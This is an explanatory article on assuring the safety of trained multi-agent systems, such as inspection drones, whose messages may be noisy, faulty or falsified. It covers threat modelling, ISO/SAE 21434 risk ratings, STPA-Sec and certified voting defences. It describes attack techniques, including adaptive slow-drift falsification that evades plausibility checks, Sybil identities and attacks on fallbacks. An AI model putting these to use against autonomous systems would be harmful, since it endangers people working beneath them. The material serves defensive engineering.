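# Deploying trained agents that exchange messages where there is noise and attack

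## How trained agents use messages, and what must be shown before they are deployed

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Warehouse robots, driverless cars, drones and some computer programs are examples. When several agents share a space or a task, their developers often let them exchange messages, so that each can act on more than its own sensors pick up. Developers increasingly train agents instead of writing rules for their behaviour by hand. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program tries actions, mostly in a simulator, and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. The result is a policy, the rule that turns an agent's observations and received messages into its next action.

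Outside the simulator, some of the messages that agents exchange will be wrong or missing because a sensor drifts, a radio link drops packets, or somebody falsifies a message. Before deployment, a developer has to show that the agents stay safe when this happens, and good results with correct messages are not evidence of that.

### Why agents exchange messages

Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026), in *Latent Telepathy*, describe two ground robots searching a building. One has turned a corner and can see that a corridor is blocked. The other is about to enter that corridor but is still behind the wall, where its own sensors cannot detect the blockage. This limit on what each robot can see is called partial observability. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that agents have a reason to communicate only when there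 are several of them and none sees everything.

Wang and colleagues simulated the corridor problem with a stationary scout that could see which of two corridors held a hazard and a second robot that had to choose between them. Messages helped only when they carried information about the hazard. When the scout sent a compressed version of its camera view, the second robot chose the clear corridor in 99.7% of runs. With an empty message it did so in 49.6%, about the rate expected by chance. Position reports did no better (48.4%), because a stationary scout sends the same coordinates whichever corridor holds the hazard.

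How much agents gain from messages also depends on what they are compared with. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026), four simulated robots, each able to sense only its nearest neighbour, reached their goals without collision 97% of the time. A variant of the same system without communication managed 31%, but a simpler policy that imitated expert demonstrations, also without messages, reached 62%. The useful comparison is with a non-communicating baseline, meaning an agent that learned from the start to act on its own sensors alone, because a system designed around messages and then stripped of them is too easy to beat.

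The effect of losing messages also depends on the task. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports tests on simulated bodies whose joints are divided among several agents. When policies optimised with messages had to act without them, the reward fell from 2527 to 982 on one body but did not fall on another.

### One time step, with ten drones

The running example is a team of ten inspection drones that photograph pipes, tanks and chimneys at an industrial site. Each drone's camera captures what is ahead of it but nothing behind the next tank, so at every step each drone broadcasts its position and the obstacles it detects. If all $N$ agents in a team send messages to each other, each agent receives $N-1$ messages per step. Here, that is nine per drone and ninety across the team.

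A time step has four parts: observe, send, receive, act. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, split it into two formulas, which in a simpler notation read:

$$m_i = f_i(x_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i(x_i, M_{-i})$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s history of observations and actions. The function $f_i$ maps this history to a message $m_i$. The policy $\pi_i$ then maps the history and $M_{-i}$, the messages from all the other agents, to an action $a_i$. For a drone, the action might be a change of speed and heading.

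The formulas assume that messages arrive in the same step in which the agents send them. Other designs include a delay. In the corridor experiment, for example, every message arrived one step late. If the drones fly at ten metres a second and act ten times a second, a position report one step old is off by a metre even when nothing in the system is faulty.

### Fixed messages and learned messages

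Engineers decide in advance what a fixed message, such as a position report, contains and how to encode it. For example, *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) mentions robot footballers that broadcast their position and their distance to the ball. Designers can also leave the content to training, and the learned message is then usually a short list of numbers whose meaning nobody chose.

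Learning a code by trial and error is hard, because a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and two untrained agents seldom hit on both halves at once. Foerster and colleagues got round this with differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). During training they wire the output of the sender's neural network straight into the input of the receiver's. When the receiver acts badly, the training algorithm calculates how each number in the message contributed to the error and carries the correction back through the channel, so the sender's network shifts towards messages that would have served the receiver better. Sukhbaatar and colleagues published a related design, CommNet, in the same month. Each agent $j$ in a team of $J$ receives the average of the other agents' internal states,

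$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'},$$

and the correction flows back through that average. They tried it on a simulated road junction where each car could see only the cells next to it, and counted a run as a failure if it contained a collision. The best version failed in 1.6% of runs, against 9.4% for cars of the same design without messages. On a harder map with four connected junctions the gain shrank to 22.5% against 26.9%.

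As early as 2016, DIAL trained agents on a slightly different channel from the one they later used, a difference that matters for deployment. In training, the messages are continuous numbers with random noise added. In use, the system reduces each number to a single bit, according to whether it is above or below zero.

For safety, the practical difference between the two kinds of message is whether anyone can check them. If a drone's reported position jumps 200 metres in a tenth of a second, a few lines of ordinary code can reject the report. There is no ready-made rule like this for a learned message of 64 numbers. Wang and colleagues call such messages opaque. Sukhbaatar and colleagues could sometimes work out what theirs meant, but only by analysing them afterwards. They found that many were close to zero, as if the cars mostly sent nothing.

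The distinction is also not sharp, because one system can combine both approaches. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) lists four things that designers must settle: what to send, when and to whom, how to combine what arrives, and how to use the result. Designers can fix each one by hand or leave it to training. The ten drones send fixed, readable messages, but a trained policy reacts to them. A person can therefore understand the message "obstacle at 40 metres, bearing north" without knowing what the policy will do when it is false.

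### What a clean simulator leaves untested

Training adjusts a policy to the situations that occur in training. If every message in the simulator is correct and arrives on time, the policy earns the most reward by relying on messages completely, and training never corrects a bad reaction to a wrong one. The policy will still output some action when it receives a wrong message, but nobody has checked what that action will be.

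The corridor experiment shows that this reliance can be complete. Wang and colleagues took policies that chose correctly every time and blanked the content of their messages, swapped in a genuine message from a different run, or replaced the content with random numbers of similar size. Each change reduced the share of correct choices to between 41% and 56%, about chance. In an earlier grid version of the task, 10 of 12 successful policies failed in the same way. The other two still worked because they had learned to peek into the corridor and turn round, a habit no one had designed.

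Agents trained without message loss can still work when messages are lost. Koirala and Campbell also trained without any loss, then switched communication off for 75% of the time steps, and in the runs they illustrate the robots still reached their goals without colliding. With communication off for 95% of the steps, only one robot finished. Developers therefore can't infer much from training on clean messages about how agents will handle message loss, so someone has to test it.

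Few researchers have tested communicating agents with noisy or lost messages. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues reviewed the practical constraints used in tests of eleven methods, all built on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between agents. Two of the eleven had been tested with noisy messages and one with lost messages. Canesse and colleagues, who study communication over narrow radio links, acknowledge that their measure of bandwidth leaves out delay and packet loss. Yet *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) calls lossy communication prevalent in most real-world settings. Because so few tests have been published, a developer can be partly excused for finding no results for their own system, but has no grounds for assuming that it would perform well.

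### Noise, faults and attacks

Noise is unintended error. Much of it is small and random, such as a position fix that is off by a metre or a packet that arrives late or not at all. A fault is a lasting kind of noise from a broken unit, such as an altimeter stuck at 40 metres. In an attack, somebody deliberately makes or alters a message to mislead the agent that receives it.

Averaging messages reduces independent random errors, but one faulty or malicious sender can still shift the result a long way. Suppose all nine of a drone's neighbours report the location of the same crane, each with an independent random error of about one metre. Averaging the nine reports cuts the typical error to about a third of a metre. If one neighbour's report is instead 90 metres off, the average moves by ten metres, even though the other eight reports are still accurate to about a metre. A broken sensor can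 cause this by accident, but an attacker can choose the most harmful moment and direction, and can adapt the false report to whatever rule the drone uses. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes this attack on an agent that steers by the average of the coordinates it receives. It adds that encrypting the channel is not enough, because an attacker who has hacked one of the agents can alter its messages before they are sent.

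Sun and colleagues also argue that unintended errors are no worse than attacks, so a defence against deliberate falsification covers accidents too. This seems right when the number of wrong messages is the same. If a drone stays safe whatever four of its nine messages contain, it does not matter whether an attacker or a loose wire corrupted those four. But their voting defence assumes that fewer than half of the messages are wrong, partly on the grounds that hardware failures usually affect a limited fraction of communications. That assumption could fail for ten drones of the same make that use the same software and satellite positioning, because one bad update or one period of satellite interference could make all nine messages wrong at once. Voting cannot expose such a common-cause error if all nine messages agree.

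Rare errors also add up over a working day. At ten steps a second, each drone receives 108,000 messages in a twenty-minute flight, so an error rate of one in 100,000 would mean roughly one wrong message per drone per flight.

### The assurance case

Safety engineers use an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a precise claim, for example that no drone comes within five metres of a structure while up to two of its nine messages are wrong. The evidence can include simulator runs, test flights, a mathematical proof and records of past failures. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats this explanation as what distinguishes an assurance case from a folder of test reports. Ten thousand safe simulated flights support the five-metre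 claim only if the simulated errors resemble those over the real site, and engineers use the argument to defend that assumption.

Two complications apply to trained agents in particular. First, different kinds of evidence can share a weakness, as *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work on safety cases. If a proof and a simulation both assume that the drones' errors are independent, a common-cause error undermines both, so having both is less reassuring than it looks. Second, the system changes, while traditional assurance cases presume a fairly stable product, as *Accountable partial understanding* observes. If the drones' policy is retrained overnight, the previous day's test flights are evidence only about the old policy.

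Every claim must also be limited to the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, traffic and radio conditions for which the developer seeks approval. For the drones, these might be one named site, daylight, wind below a set speed, no other aircraft, and a radio link that delivers at least a set share of messages.

An agent's fallback is what it does once it stops relying on some or all messages. Koirala and Campbell's robots use a simple one. Each keeps a short plan of its next movements, and when messages stop it continues with the last plan, which it can adjust using its own sensors. Koirala and Campbell present this as an answer to both unreliable and missing messages, but the test they report covers only missing ones. An agent can easily detect that messages have stopped, but a false message looks like any other, so a fallback against falsified messages also needs something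 to trigger it. No single fallback is safe everywhere. For example, a drone can safely hover in place over an empty yard, but not above a chimney that has started to vent hot gas.

For the ten drones, the developer has three claims to support:

1. The threats are identified. The developer has written down what could make the messages wrong, by accident or on purpose, and how many messages each cause could affect at once.
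2. Behaviour stays safe when messages are wrong within stated limits. The limits say how many of the nine may be wrong, by how much and for how long.
3. The fallback is safe beyond those limits. The drones detect in time that they can no longer trust the messages, and what they do next does not create a new danger.

The claims have to leave no gap between them. If the policy is safe with up to two wrong messages and the fallback starts only once the drone detects five, then no claim covers three or four wrong messages, and an adaptive attacker would aim for that gap.

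## Threat modelling: who could corrupt a message, and how

The drone developer's first claim is that the threats have been identified. This claim is supported by a threat model, a written statement of assumptions about what an attacker can know, reach and change. Every later test or proof holds only for the attacker described there, so an omission in the threat model affects the whole assurance case.

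### From one drone's sensor to another drone's policy

Suppose drone 3 measures its distance to a crane, writes the result into a message and broadcasts it, and drone 7 receives the message and feeds it to its policy. Something can go wrong at each stage.

A sensor's measurement can be false before drone 3 writes its message. A range finder can drift, or somebody on the ground can make it give a false reading. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a drone wargame in which the attacking team proposed using mirrors against the laser scanner and interference against satellite positioning. Drone 3 would then report a wrong value even though its software worked correctly.

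At the sender, an attacker who has taken over drone 3 can make it report anything, including different things to different neighbours.

An attacker on the radio channel may alter a message, block it, delay it, or replay it (resend a genuine old message). Jamming blocks messages by drowning out the radio signal. Delay is harmful even if the message was accurate when sent. At the drones' speed, a half-second delay puts a position report off by five metres, which is the minimum distance the developer wants to guarantee between drones and structures.

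The receiver also has weaknesses. A flood of messages can keep drone 7's processor so busy that it handles the useful ones late. If the drone's clock is wrong, it may accept old messages as new.

These causes have only a few effects on what drone 7 receives: a message is missing, out of date, false, or from a sender that does not exist. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) distinguishes attacks that alter existing messages from those that inject new ones, and broadcast attacks, which change what every agent hears, from single-victim attacks, which affect only one. If only drone 7 hears that the crane is 90 metres away, it can discover the discrepancy by comparing its messages with drone 8's. That comparison would not reveal a broadcast attack, because both drones would have heard the same thing.

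### What encryption and signatures can stop

Encryption scrambles a message so that only holders of a key can read it. A digital signature is a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. Any receiver can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody altered the message on the way. An outsider without drone 3's secret key also cannot pose as drone 3.

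A replayed message still has a valid signature, so engineers add a timestamp or sequence number and have receivers reject old messages. Neither measure prevents jamming or delay. A drone that rejects an altered message is left without one, so an attacker who alters every message has the same effect as one who jams the channel. Signatures turn false messages from outsiders into missing ones, which helps only if the drones can operate safely when messages are missing.

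Signatures, like encryption, do little against a valid participant that sends false data. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies cars that share sensor data and assumes an attacker who controls one of the cars, including its software and radio. The car sends the false data under its own valid identity, so no authentication scheme on the channel helps. An honest drone with a broken sensor poses the same problem, because its signature correctly shows who sent the message even though the content is false.

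It still helps to know who sent a message. If drone 7 catches drone 3 in a false report, it can discount drone 3's later messages. It can also count how many separate senders disagree. Both checks depend on each drone having exactly one identity.

### What the attacker can do

Some of the choices in a threat model fit into a formula. Let $m_j$ be the message that drone $j$ would have sent under normal conditions and $m'_j$ the message that reaches drone 7's policy. A threat model can then limit the attacker by

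$$\#\{j : m'_j \neq m_j\} \le C \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert m'_j - m_j \rVert \le \Delta \ \text{ for every } j.$$

$C$ is the largest number of wrong messages in one time step, and $\Delta$ is the largest change to any one of them. The under-half assumption of Sun and colleagues limits $C$ but not $\Delta$, while Standen and colleagues limit both. For deliberate attacks, Sun and colleagues justify their assumption by arguing that an attacker needs resources to take over each channel and that somebody would probably notice an attack on the majority.

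The developer needs evidence for both a limit on how many messages are corrupted ($C$) and a limit on how much each one changes ($\Delta$), because they cover different cases. If satellite interference shifts all nine reported positions by three metres, then $C=9$ and $\Delta$ is small, so a proof that drone 7 is safe when two messages are wrong by any amount does not apply. A proof for small changes to all nine messages would still leave out a single report that is 90 metres off.

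A limit per step also does not determine whether messages from the same senders are wrong each time. If the attacker can pick a different two of the nine at every step, all nine senders will appear unreliable within half a second. A defence that learns over time which neighbours to trust would then fail.

The developer must also decide what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim's policy, and a black-box attacker does not. Standen and colleagues assume white-box knowledge because they want to find the worst case. Zhang and colleagues assume partial knowledge because cars that share data usually run the same perception model, so an attacker can study the copy in their own car. Their attacker does not know how the victim plans its route and cannot see what the other cars are sending at that moment. All ten drones run the same policy, so anyone who gets hold of one can study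 the policy of all ten. Assuming a black-box attacker would be unwise unless the developer can account for every drone ever sold or lost.

An adaptive attacker responds to the defence. Suppose drone 7 rejects any obstacle report that jumps by more than a metre between steps. An attacker who shifts the crane's reported position by half a metre each step passes every check, and the report is ten metres off after two seconds. Zhang and colleagues rely on this kind of slow displacement because the defences they examined check for large discrepancies. A test that replaces the messages with random numbers would never produce this attack.

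The timing of an attack matters because a false message is harmless at most moments. A false report does no harm while a drone is over an empty yard, but the same report beside a chimney could cause a crash. If attacks can come at any time, testers should concentrate on the worst moments, because randomly timed tests will seldom hit them. Standen and colleagues call the choice of which time steps to attack the attack's tempo, and they also search for the messages that most influence the victim.

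The last part of the threat model is whether the attacker has to stay unnoticed. This restricts the attacker a great deal, since it rules out jamming and crude falsehoods. But an attacker avoids detection only when detection has consequences, so the restriction doesn't apply if the drones have no working detector or nobody acts on its alarms. Sun and colleagues add that a false message is harder to trace than odd behaviour, because the agent whose message the attacker changed keeps flying normally.

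### One drone under many names

In a Sybil attack, one participant sends messages under several invented identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* describes this problem for computer networks that rely on having many members to guard against faulty ones. The extra members give no protection if one participant is posing as all of them.

The arithmetic for the drones is short. If one of drone 7's neighbours is compromised and the other eight are honest, one message in nine is false, well under half. Now let the compromised drone invent $s$ further identities. The false share becomes

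$$\frac{1+s}{9+s},$$

which reaches one half at $s=7$, when eight of sixteen messages are false. The attacker still controls one drone. Sun and colleagues' argument that every further false message costs the attacker something no longer applies, because an invented identity costs almost nothing. A limit stated as a count fails even sooner: with two invented identities, one drone exceeds the developer's limit of two wrong messages. *Crowd Vetting* (2020) considers teams in which fake robots outnumber real ones by ten to one.

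An attacker doesn't need a majority to do damage. Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, simulated eight drones that explore buildings, forests and tunnels together. Each drone announces where it is heading and shares its map, so the others go elsewhere. Without an attacker, the team explored 99.8% of the space. One fake identity that sent random scans cut this to 92.7%, and eight cut it to 75.1%. Eight such fakes left 45% of an office unexplored but only 12% of a warehouse, because a false wall across an office doorway hides the whole room. The attack caused no collisions, but the mission ended early because the honest drones wrongly registered it as complete. For the inspection team, the equivalent would be a map that marks a corroded pipe as done when nobody has photographed it.

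The drones in this simulation did not sign their messages, and Mahesh and colleagues looked for defences that use only sensors and maps. The most useful was a quarantine rule, under which a drone ignores an identity until it has seen a body at that identity's claimed position, or until two drones it has already seen report seeing one there. Against four fakes, this rule reduced false map entries to about 60 per map, the level of an unattacked team. But when two compromised drones ran four fakes each, 1,386 false entries remained, probably because each attacker vouched for the other's fakes, though the study did not isolate the cause. Fakes that claimed to be 0.3 metres from a real drone also got through until a further rule allowed each visible body only one identity. In 2,350 missions, teammates wrongly rejected only two honest drones, both in larger teams of sixteen.

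A developer who bases an argument on these results should state their limits. The compromised drone never sent false information under its own name, and the fake drones beside real ones kept a fixed distance instead of adapting to the rule that detected them.

Checking identities before the flight is simpler if the team is fixed. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. An authority that issues certificates can stop them, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that it must ensure each participant gets only one, and that Douceur offers no method for this. Someone who owns all ten drones can do it with a list of ten keys that nobody can extend during a flight. If an attacker copies an existing drone's identity, the copies share its signature, so drone 7 can count them as one sender, as *On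 the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) proposes. Spare drones in a cupboard are the weak point because each holds its own valid key. Open groups, such as cars on a public road, have no fixed list and depend on certificates that an authority can revoke.

### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

So far the threats are an unranked list. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, provides a procedure for ranking them, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, divide it into seven activities. It doesn't apply to drones as such, but the steps carry over:

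1. Identify the assets. One asset is the obstacle report, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that nobody has falsified it. The analysts also write down the damage scenario that would follow if this property failed: a drone flies into a crane.
2. Identify threat scenarios. A neighbour sends a false obstacle report. Analysts often work through a checklist such as STRIDE, which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) gives as an example and which includes spoofing, tampering and denial of service.
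3. Rate the impact from negligible to severe, separately for safety, finances, operations and privacy.
4. Analyse the attack paths. The attacker might reach the drone through its radio, through the computer that distributes updates, or by hand in the storage container. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes two directions of search: down from the threat with an attack tree, or up from known weaknesses.
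5. Rate how feasible each path is, from very low to high. When several paths lead to the same threat, analysts can take the easiest.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

Feasibility is the least certain of these ratings. One of the standard's example methods adds up points for what the attacker needs, and a higher total means a less feasible attack. The table uses that method's scale to give illustrative ratings for the path through the storage container, before and after someone publishes a working attack.

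| What the attacker needs | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | up to six months: 17 | up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the drone | restricted: 3 | public: 0 |
| Opportunity | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | specialised: 4 | specialised: 4 |
| Total and rating | 34, very low | 12, high |

The drone is the same in both columns. Another of the standard's example methods is based only on how close the attacker has to get, and rates every path that needs physical access as very low, regardless of date or design. Breier and Hou found that the points method could give the same hardware attack any of the four ratings, depending on what was publicly known and who the attacker was. With major impact, the attack's risk value ranged from 1 to 4. A developer who presents a risk value should therefore also state the method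 and the assumed attacker, and repeat the rating when new attacks become public.

### Hazard analysis with STPA-Sec

TARA starts from what an attacker might want to corrupt, so it can miss accidental faults such as a loose antenna. STPA-Sec starts from the losses to be prevented, and extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method, to deliberate interference. Young and Leveson (2013) presented it in *Systems thinking for safety and security* as a way to shift attention from the threat to the system structure that lets the threat cause a loss.

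In the first step, the analysts name the losses they will not accept, such as an injured worker, and the hazards that lead to them, such as a drone within five metres of a structure. In the second step, they draw the control structure. For the drones, the operator instructs the ground station, the ground station assigns routes, and each drone's policy controls its motors. Sensor readings and messages from neighbouring drones serve as feedback.

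The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses that the same command can be safe or unsafe depending on the situation. A command to fly forward, for example, is unsafe when the crane is in the way. The analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, withhold it, give it too early or too late (such as braking a second late), or end it at the wrong time.

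The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. The policy may command the drone to fly forward based on a false picture of the site, because the neighbour's range finder drifted, the report was old, or an attacker wrote it. Or the policy may give the right command but the drone carries it out late, perhaps because a flood of messages has overloaded the processor. A rule that drone 7's own range finder can always override a neighbour's report of free space covers all three causes of the false picture, so the developer does not have to guess which is most likely.

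The method also finds dangers that involve no attacker. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (2026), Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues applied a variant of STPA to a Norwegian military training course in which operators controlled up to three drones. They found degraded communication, too many alerts, and operators who could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion.

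A list of threats can miss many attacks. In a wargame by Walsh and colleagues, defenders used STPA-Sec to protect a drone swarm that watched the perimeter of a base, while a second team with incomplete knowledge of the system designed 21 attacks. The defenders failed to anticipate 52% of them, and 48% succeeded at least in part. This was a single exercise, and at least one outcome still needed practical testing, so the percentages are weak evidence about other systems. The individual attacks are more instructive. In one, the attackers used ambiguous signals to draw a drone off its route, exploiting its correct habit of investigating anything unclear. In another, they caused sensor failures to trigger the drone's own fail-safes. Fallbacks are therefore possible targets and belong in the threat model.

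STPA-Sec also misses security problems that do not affect safety. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* gives confidentiality as an example. An eavesdropper who maps the industrial site from the drones' broadcasts causes no collision, but TARA would cover this threat under its privacy, financial or operational ratings.

### The threat table for the ten drones

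The table below combines the two methods. It rates how severe the harm could be if the countermeasure failed, using the four levels of ISO/SAE 21434. The ratings assume that people work beneath the drones.

| Entry point | Effect on the receiving drone | Severity | Countermeasure | Assumption to check in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drone's sensor, faulty or misled | One of nine messages is false but has a valid signature | Severe | Comparison with own sensors and other neighbours | At most two senders disagree with the rest at once |
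| Satellite positioning across the site | All nine positions shift together | Severe | Second position source that does not use satellites | The two sources agree within two metres |
| Compromised drone | False messages with a valid signature, perhaps different for each neighbour | Severe | Own range finder overrules reports of free space; limit on any one sender's influence | At most two drones are compromised |
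| Alteration in transit | Signature check fails, so the message is missing | Moderate | Signatures; safe behaviour with fewer messages | Keys remain secret; failed checks stay rare |
| Replay or delay | Position is off by one metre per tenth of a second | Severe | Time stamps; rejection of old messages | Clocks agree and delay stays within the tested range |
| Jamming | No messages arrive | Major | Fallback | The fallback is safe at every point of the route |
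| Invented identities | More than nine apparent senders | Severe | Fixed list of ten keys, each counted once | Spare drones' keys are inactive |
| Flood of messages | Useful messages and commands are late | Major | Limit on messages processed per sender | Each step finishes within a tenth of a second |
| Faulty or malicious update | All ten drones may be wrong in the same way | Severe | Signed updates; trial on one drone away from people | No update reaches the whole team before the trial ends |

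The last column is included because the table will go out of date. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a developer who retains a risk because of an assumption records the reasoning as a claim and can then monitor it. The drones' logs make this monitoring practical for most rows. For example, if three senders disagree with the rest during one flight, the assumed limit of two is wrong, and the developer has to revisit every test and proof that relied on it.

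The limit on compromised drones is harder to monitor, because an unnoticed takeover leaves no trace in the log. The developer can compare each drone's software with a reference copy before take-off, but this misses an attacker who gets in during the flight. Setting the limit at two is therefore partly a judgement about who would want to attack this site and what resources they would have, and the developer should present it as a judgement in the assurance case.

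## Mathematical guarantees that an agent will not be misled

In the threat table, the drone developer assumes that at most two of a drone's nine neighbours send false messages at once. Tests cannot show that a drone copes with every possible pair of false messages, because there are too many to try. A certificate can show this within limits. It is a mathematical guarantee about an agent's behaviour that holds under stated conditions, whatever the attacker writes. Ablated Message Ensemble provides a certificate for a single drone's action, and resilient consensus provides one for a number the whole team has to agree on, such as the height of a crane.

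### Voting over small groups of messages

Sun and colleagues built Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) on the idea that honest messages usually overlap. If several neighbours can see the same obstacle, an agent should make much the same decision from a few of their messages as from all of them.

During training, the drone receives all its messages, but the training program passes only $k$ of them, picked at random at every step, to the drone's policy. Training involves no attacks and works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. The resulting policy can act on any $k$ messages.

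In use, the drone runs this policy once for every possible group of $k$ messages and collects the proposed actions. If the actions are discrete (chosen from a fixed list, such as left, right and climb), the drone takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as a speed and a heading, it takes the median (middle value) of each number separately.

With $N$ agents, a drone receives $N-1$ messages, of which up to $C$ may be false. Call a group clean if it contains no false message and tainted otherwise. For continuous actions, the guarantee requires that clean groups outnumber tainted ones:

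$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The left side counts the clean groups, and the right side is half of all groups. To see why this is enough, suppose three of five numbers are trustworthy. The attacker can set the other two to anything, but cannot move the median below the smallest trustworthy number or above the largest. Likewise, the drone's median always lies between the lowest and highest values that clean groups propose.

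For discrete actions, the condition concerns $u_{\max}$, the number of votes for the winning action:

$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

The right side is the number of tainted groups. If the winning action has more votes than that, at least one clean group voted for it, so it is an action the policy would have chosen from honest messages.

The developer can check the median condition before take-off, because it depends only on $N$, $C$ and $k$. The voting condition depends on the votes cast, so the drone has to count them at every step, which it can do without knowing which messages are false.

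### The numbers for ten drones

When $N=10$, $k=2$ and $C=2$, the nine messages form 36 pairs. The seven honest messages form 21 of these pairs, and the other 15 contain at least one false message. The median condition holds because 21 is more than half of 36. A discrete action needs at least 16 votes, one more than the number of pairs containing a false message.

Suppose 11 of the 21 clean pairs vote to climb and the other 10 vote to turn left, while the attacker gets all 15 tainted pairs to vote to fly forward. Flying forward wins, but with only 15 votes, so the check fails and the drone has a reason to start its fallback. If 16 clean pairs agree on one action, the attacker can neither outvote them nor make the check fail.

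The table shows how many groups are clean for other choices. The median condition holds when there is one false message, when $k=1$, and in the case just described. It fails everywhere else in the table.

| False messages | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 9 | 28 of 36 | 56 of 84 | 70 of 126 |
| 2 | 7 of 9 | 21 of 36 | 35 of 84 | 35 of 126 |
| 3 | 6 of 9 | 15 of 36 | 20 of 84 | 15 of 126 |
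| 4 | 5 of 9 | 10 of 36 | 10 of 84 | 5 of 126 |

A smaller $k$ therefore tolerates more false messages but gives the policy less information for each proposal. Sun and colleagues found in experiments that agents with a larger $k$ earned more reward when nobody attacked. They recommend the largest $k$ that satisfies the median condition for the expected number of false messages. They also suggest removing suspicious messages before the vote, which would allow a larger $k$. With 30 agents and three false messages, the largest permissible $k$ is 5. If an agent removes one false message, the limit rises to 8. But if it removes an honest message by mistake, three of the remaining 28 messages are false, and $k=8$ does not meet the condition.

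Running the policy 36 times per step takes little compute for a small network, so a team of ten drones can use every pair. For 30 agents and $k=5$, it would take 118,755 runs. Sun and colleagues therefore offer a version that uses a random sample of the groups. Its guarantee holds only with some probability. If the ten drones used this version with two false messages, a single random pair would be clean with a probability of 58% at each step, and the median of five random pairs would be covered by the guarantee with a probability of 66%. At ten steps a second, a drone that relied on one random pair would have less than a 0.5% chance of drawing clean pairs for a whole second.

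### Experiments with adaptive attackers

Sun and colleagues tested AME with $k=2$ in three simulated tasks. In the first, nine agents searched a flat world for food of their own colour and told each other where they had seen food that others needed. In the second, ten distributors restocked three products for 300 buyers and shared the demand they had observed. In the third, nine agents each examined small patches of a handwritten digit and exchanged learned messages to identify the digit.

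The attacks targeted one victim agent at a time. Some followed simple rules, such as sending random extreme values or reporting the most popular product as the least popular. The strongest attacker was adaptive and used reinforcement learning to find the messages that most reduced the victim's reward.

With one or two false messages, the AME agents in the food and inventory tasks earned about as much as without an attack, which fits the theory. Undefended agents lost much of their reward. Under adaptive attackers, both they and agents trained against a learned attacker sometimes did worse than the non-communicating baseline. Sun and colleagues suspect that this training failed because there were many agents, any channel could be attacked, and the changes to the messages were large.

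AME also did better than the other agents when three messages were false, which is more than the guarantee covers. The guarantee is for the worst possible attack, which even a trained attacker may not find. In the digit task, AME protected agents whose messages were learned codes, so the method does not depend on readable messages. This is useful to a developer who cannot write plausibility checks for such codes.

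The experiments are weaker evidence for drones than the proof is. In the food and inventory tasks, one agent's actions did not affect the others, so no victim could collide with a teammate. The proof of the reward guarantee also treats the other agents' policies as fixed. Ten drones in one airspace constantly affect each other, and an attacker could mislead several of them at once.

### An action can be certified and still be dangerous

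AME keeps an agent's action within what clean messages would suggest. Whether such an action is safe is a separate matter.

For continuous actions, a value between two safe values may be unsafe. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the intermediate value is safe: if some clean groups propose that a car travel at 40 miles per hour and others propose 50, then 45 is also safe. But suppose a drone is approaching a chimney, and 11 of the 21 clean pairs propose passing it 20 degrees to the left while 10 propose 20 degrees to the right. If the attacker finds two messages that make all 15 tainted pairs propose flying straight ahead, the sorted list has 11 values at −20, 15 at 0 and 10 at +20. The median is 0, which is within the range of the clean proposals, so the guarantee holds even though the drone hits the chimney. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that actions inside the clean range may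 be unsafe in extreme cases. The developer can avoid this failure by having the policy choose among whole manoeuvres, or by having ordinary code reject any heading that crosses a known obstacle.

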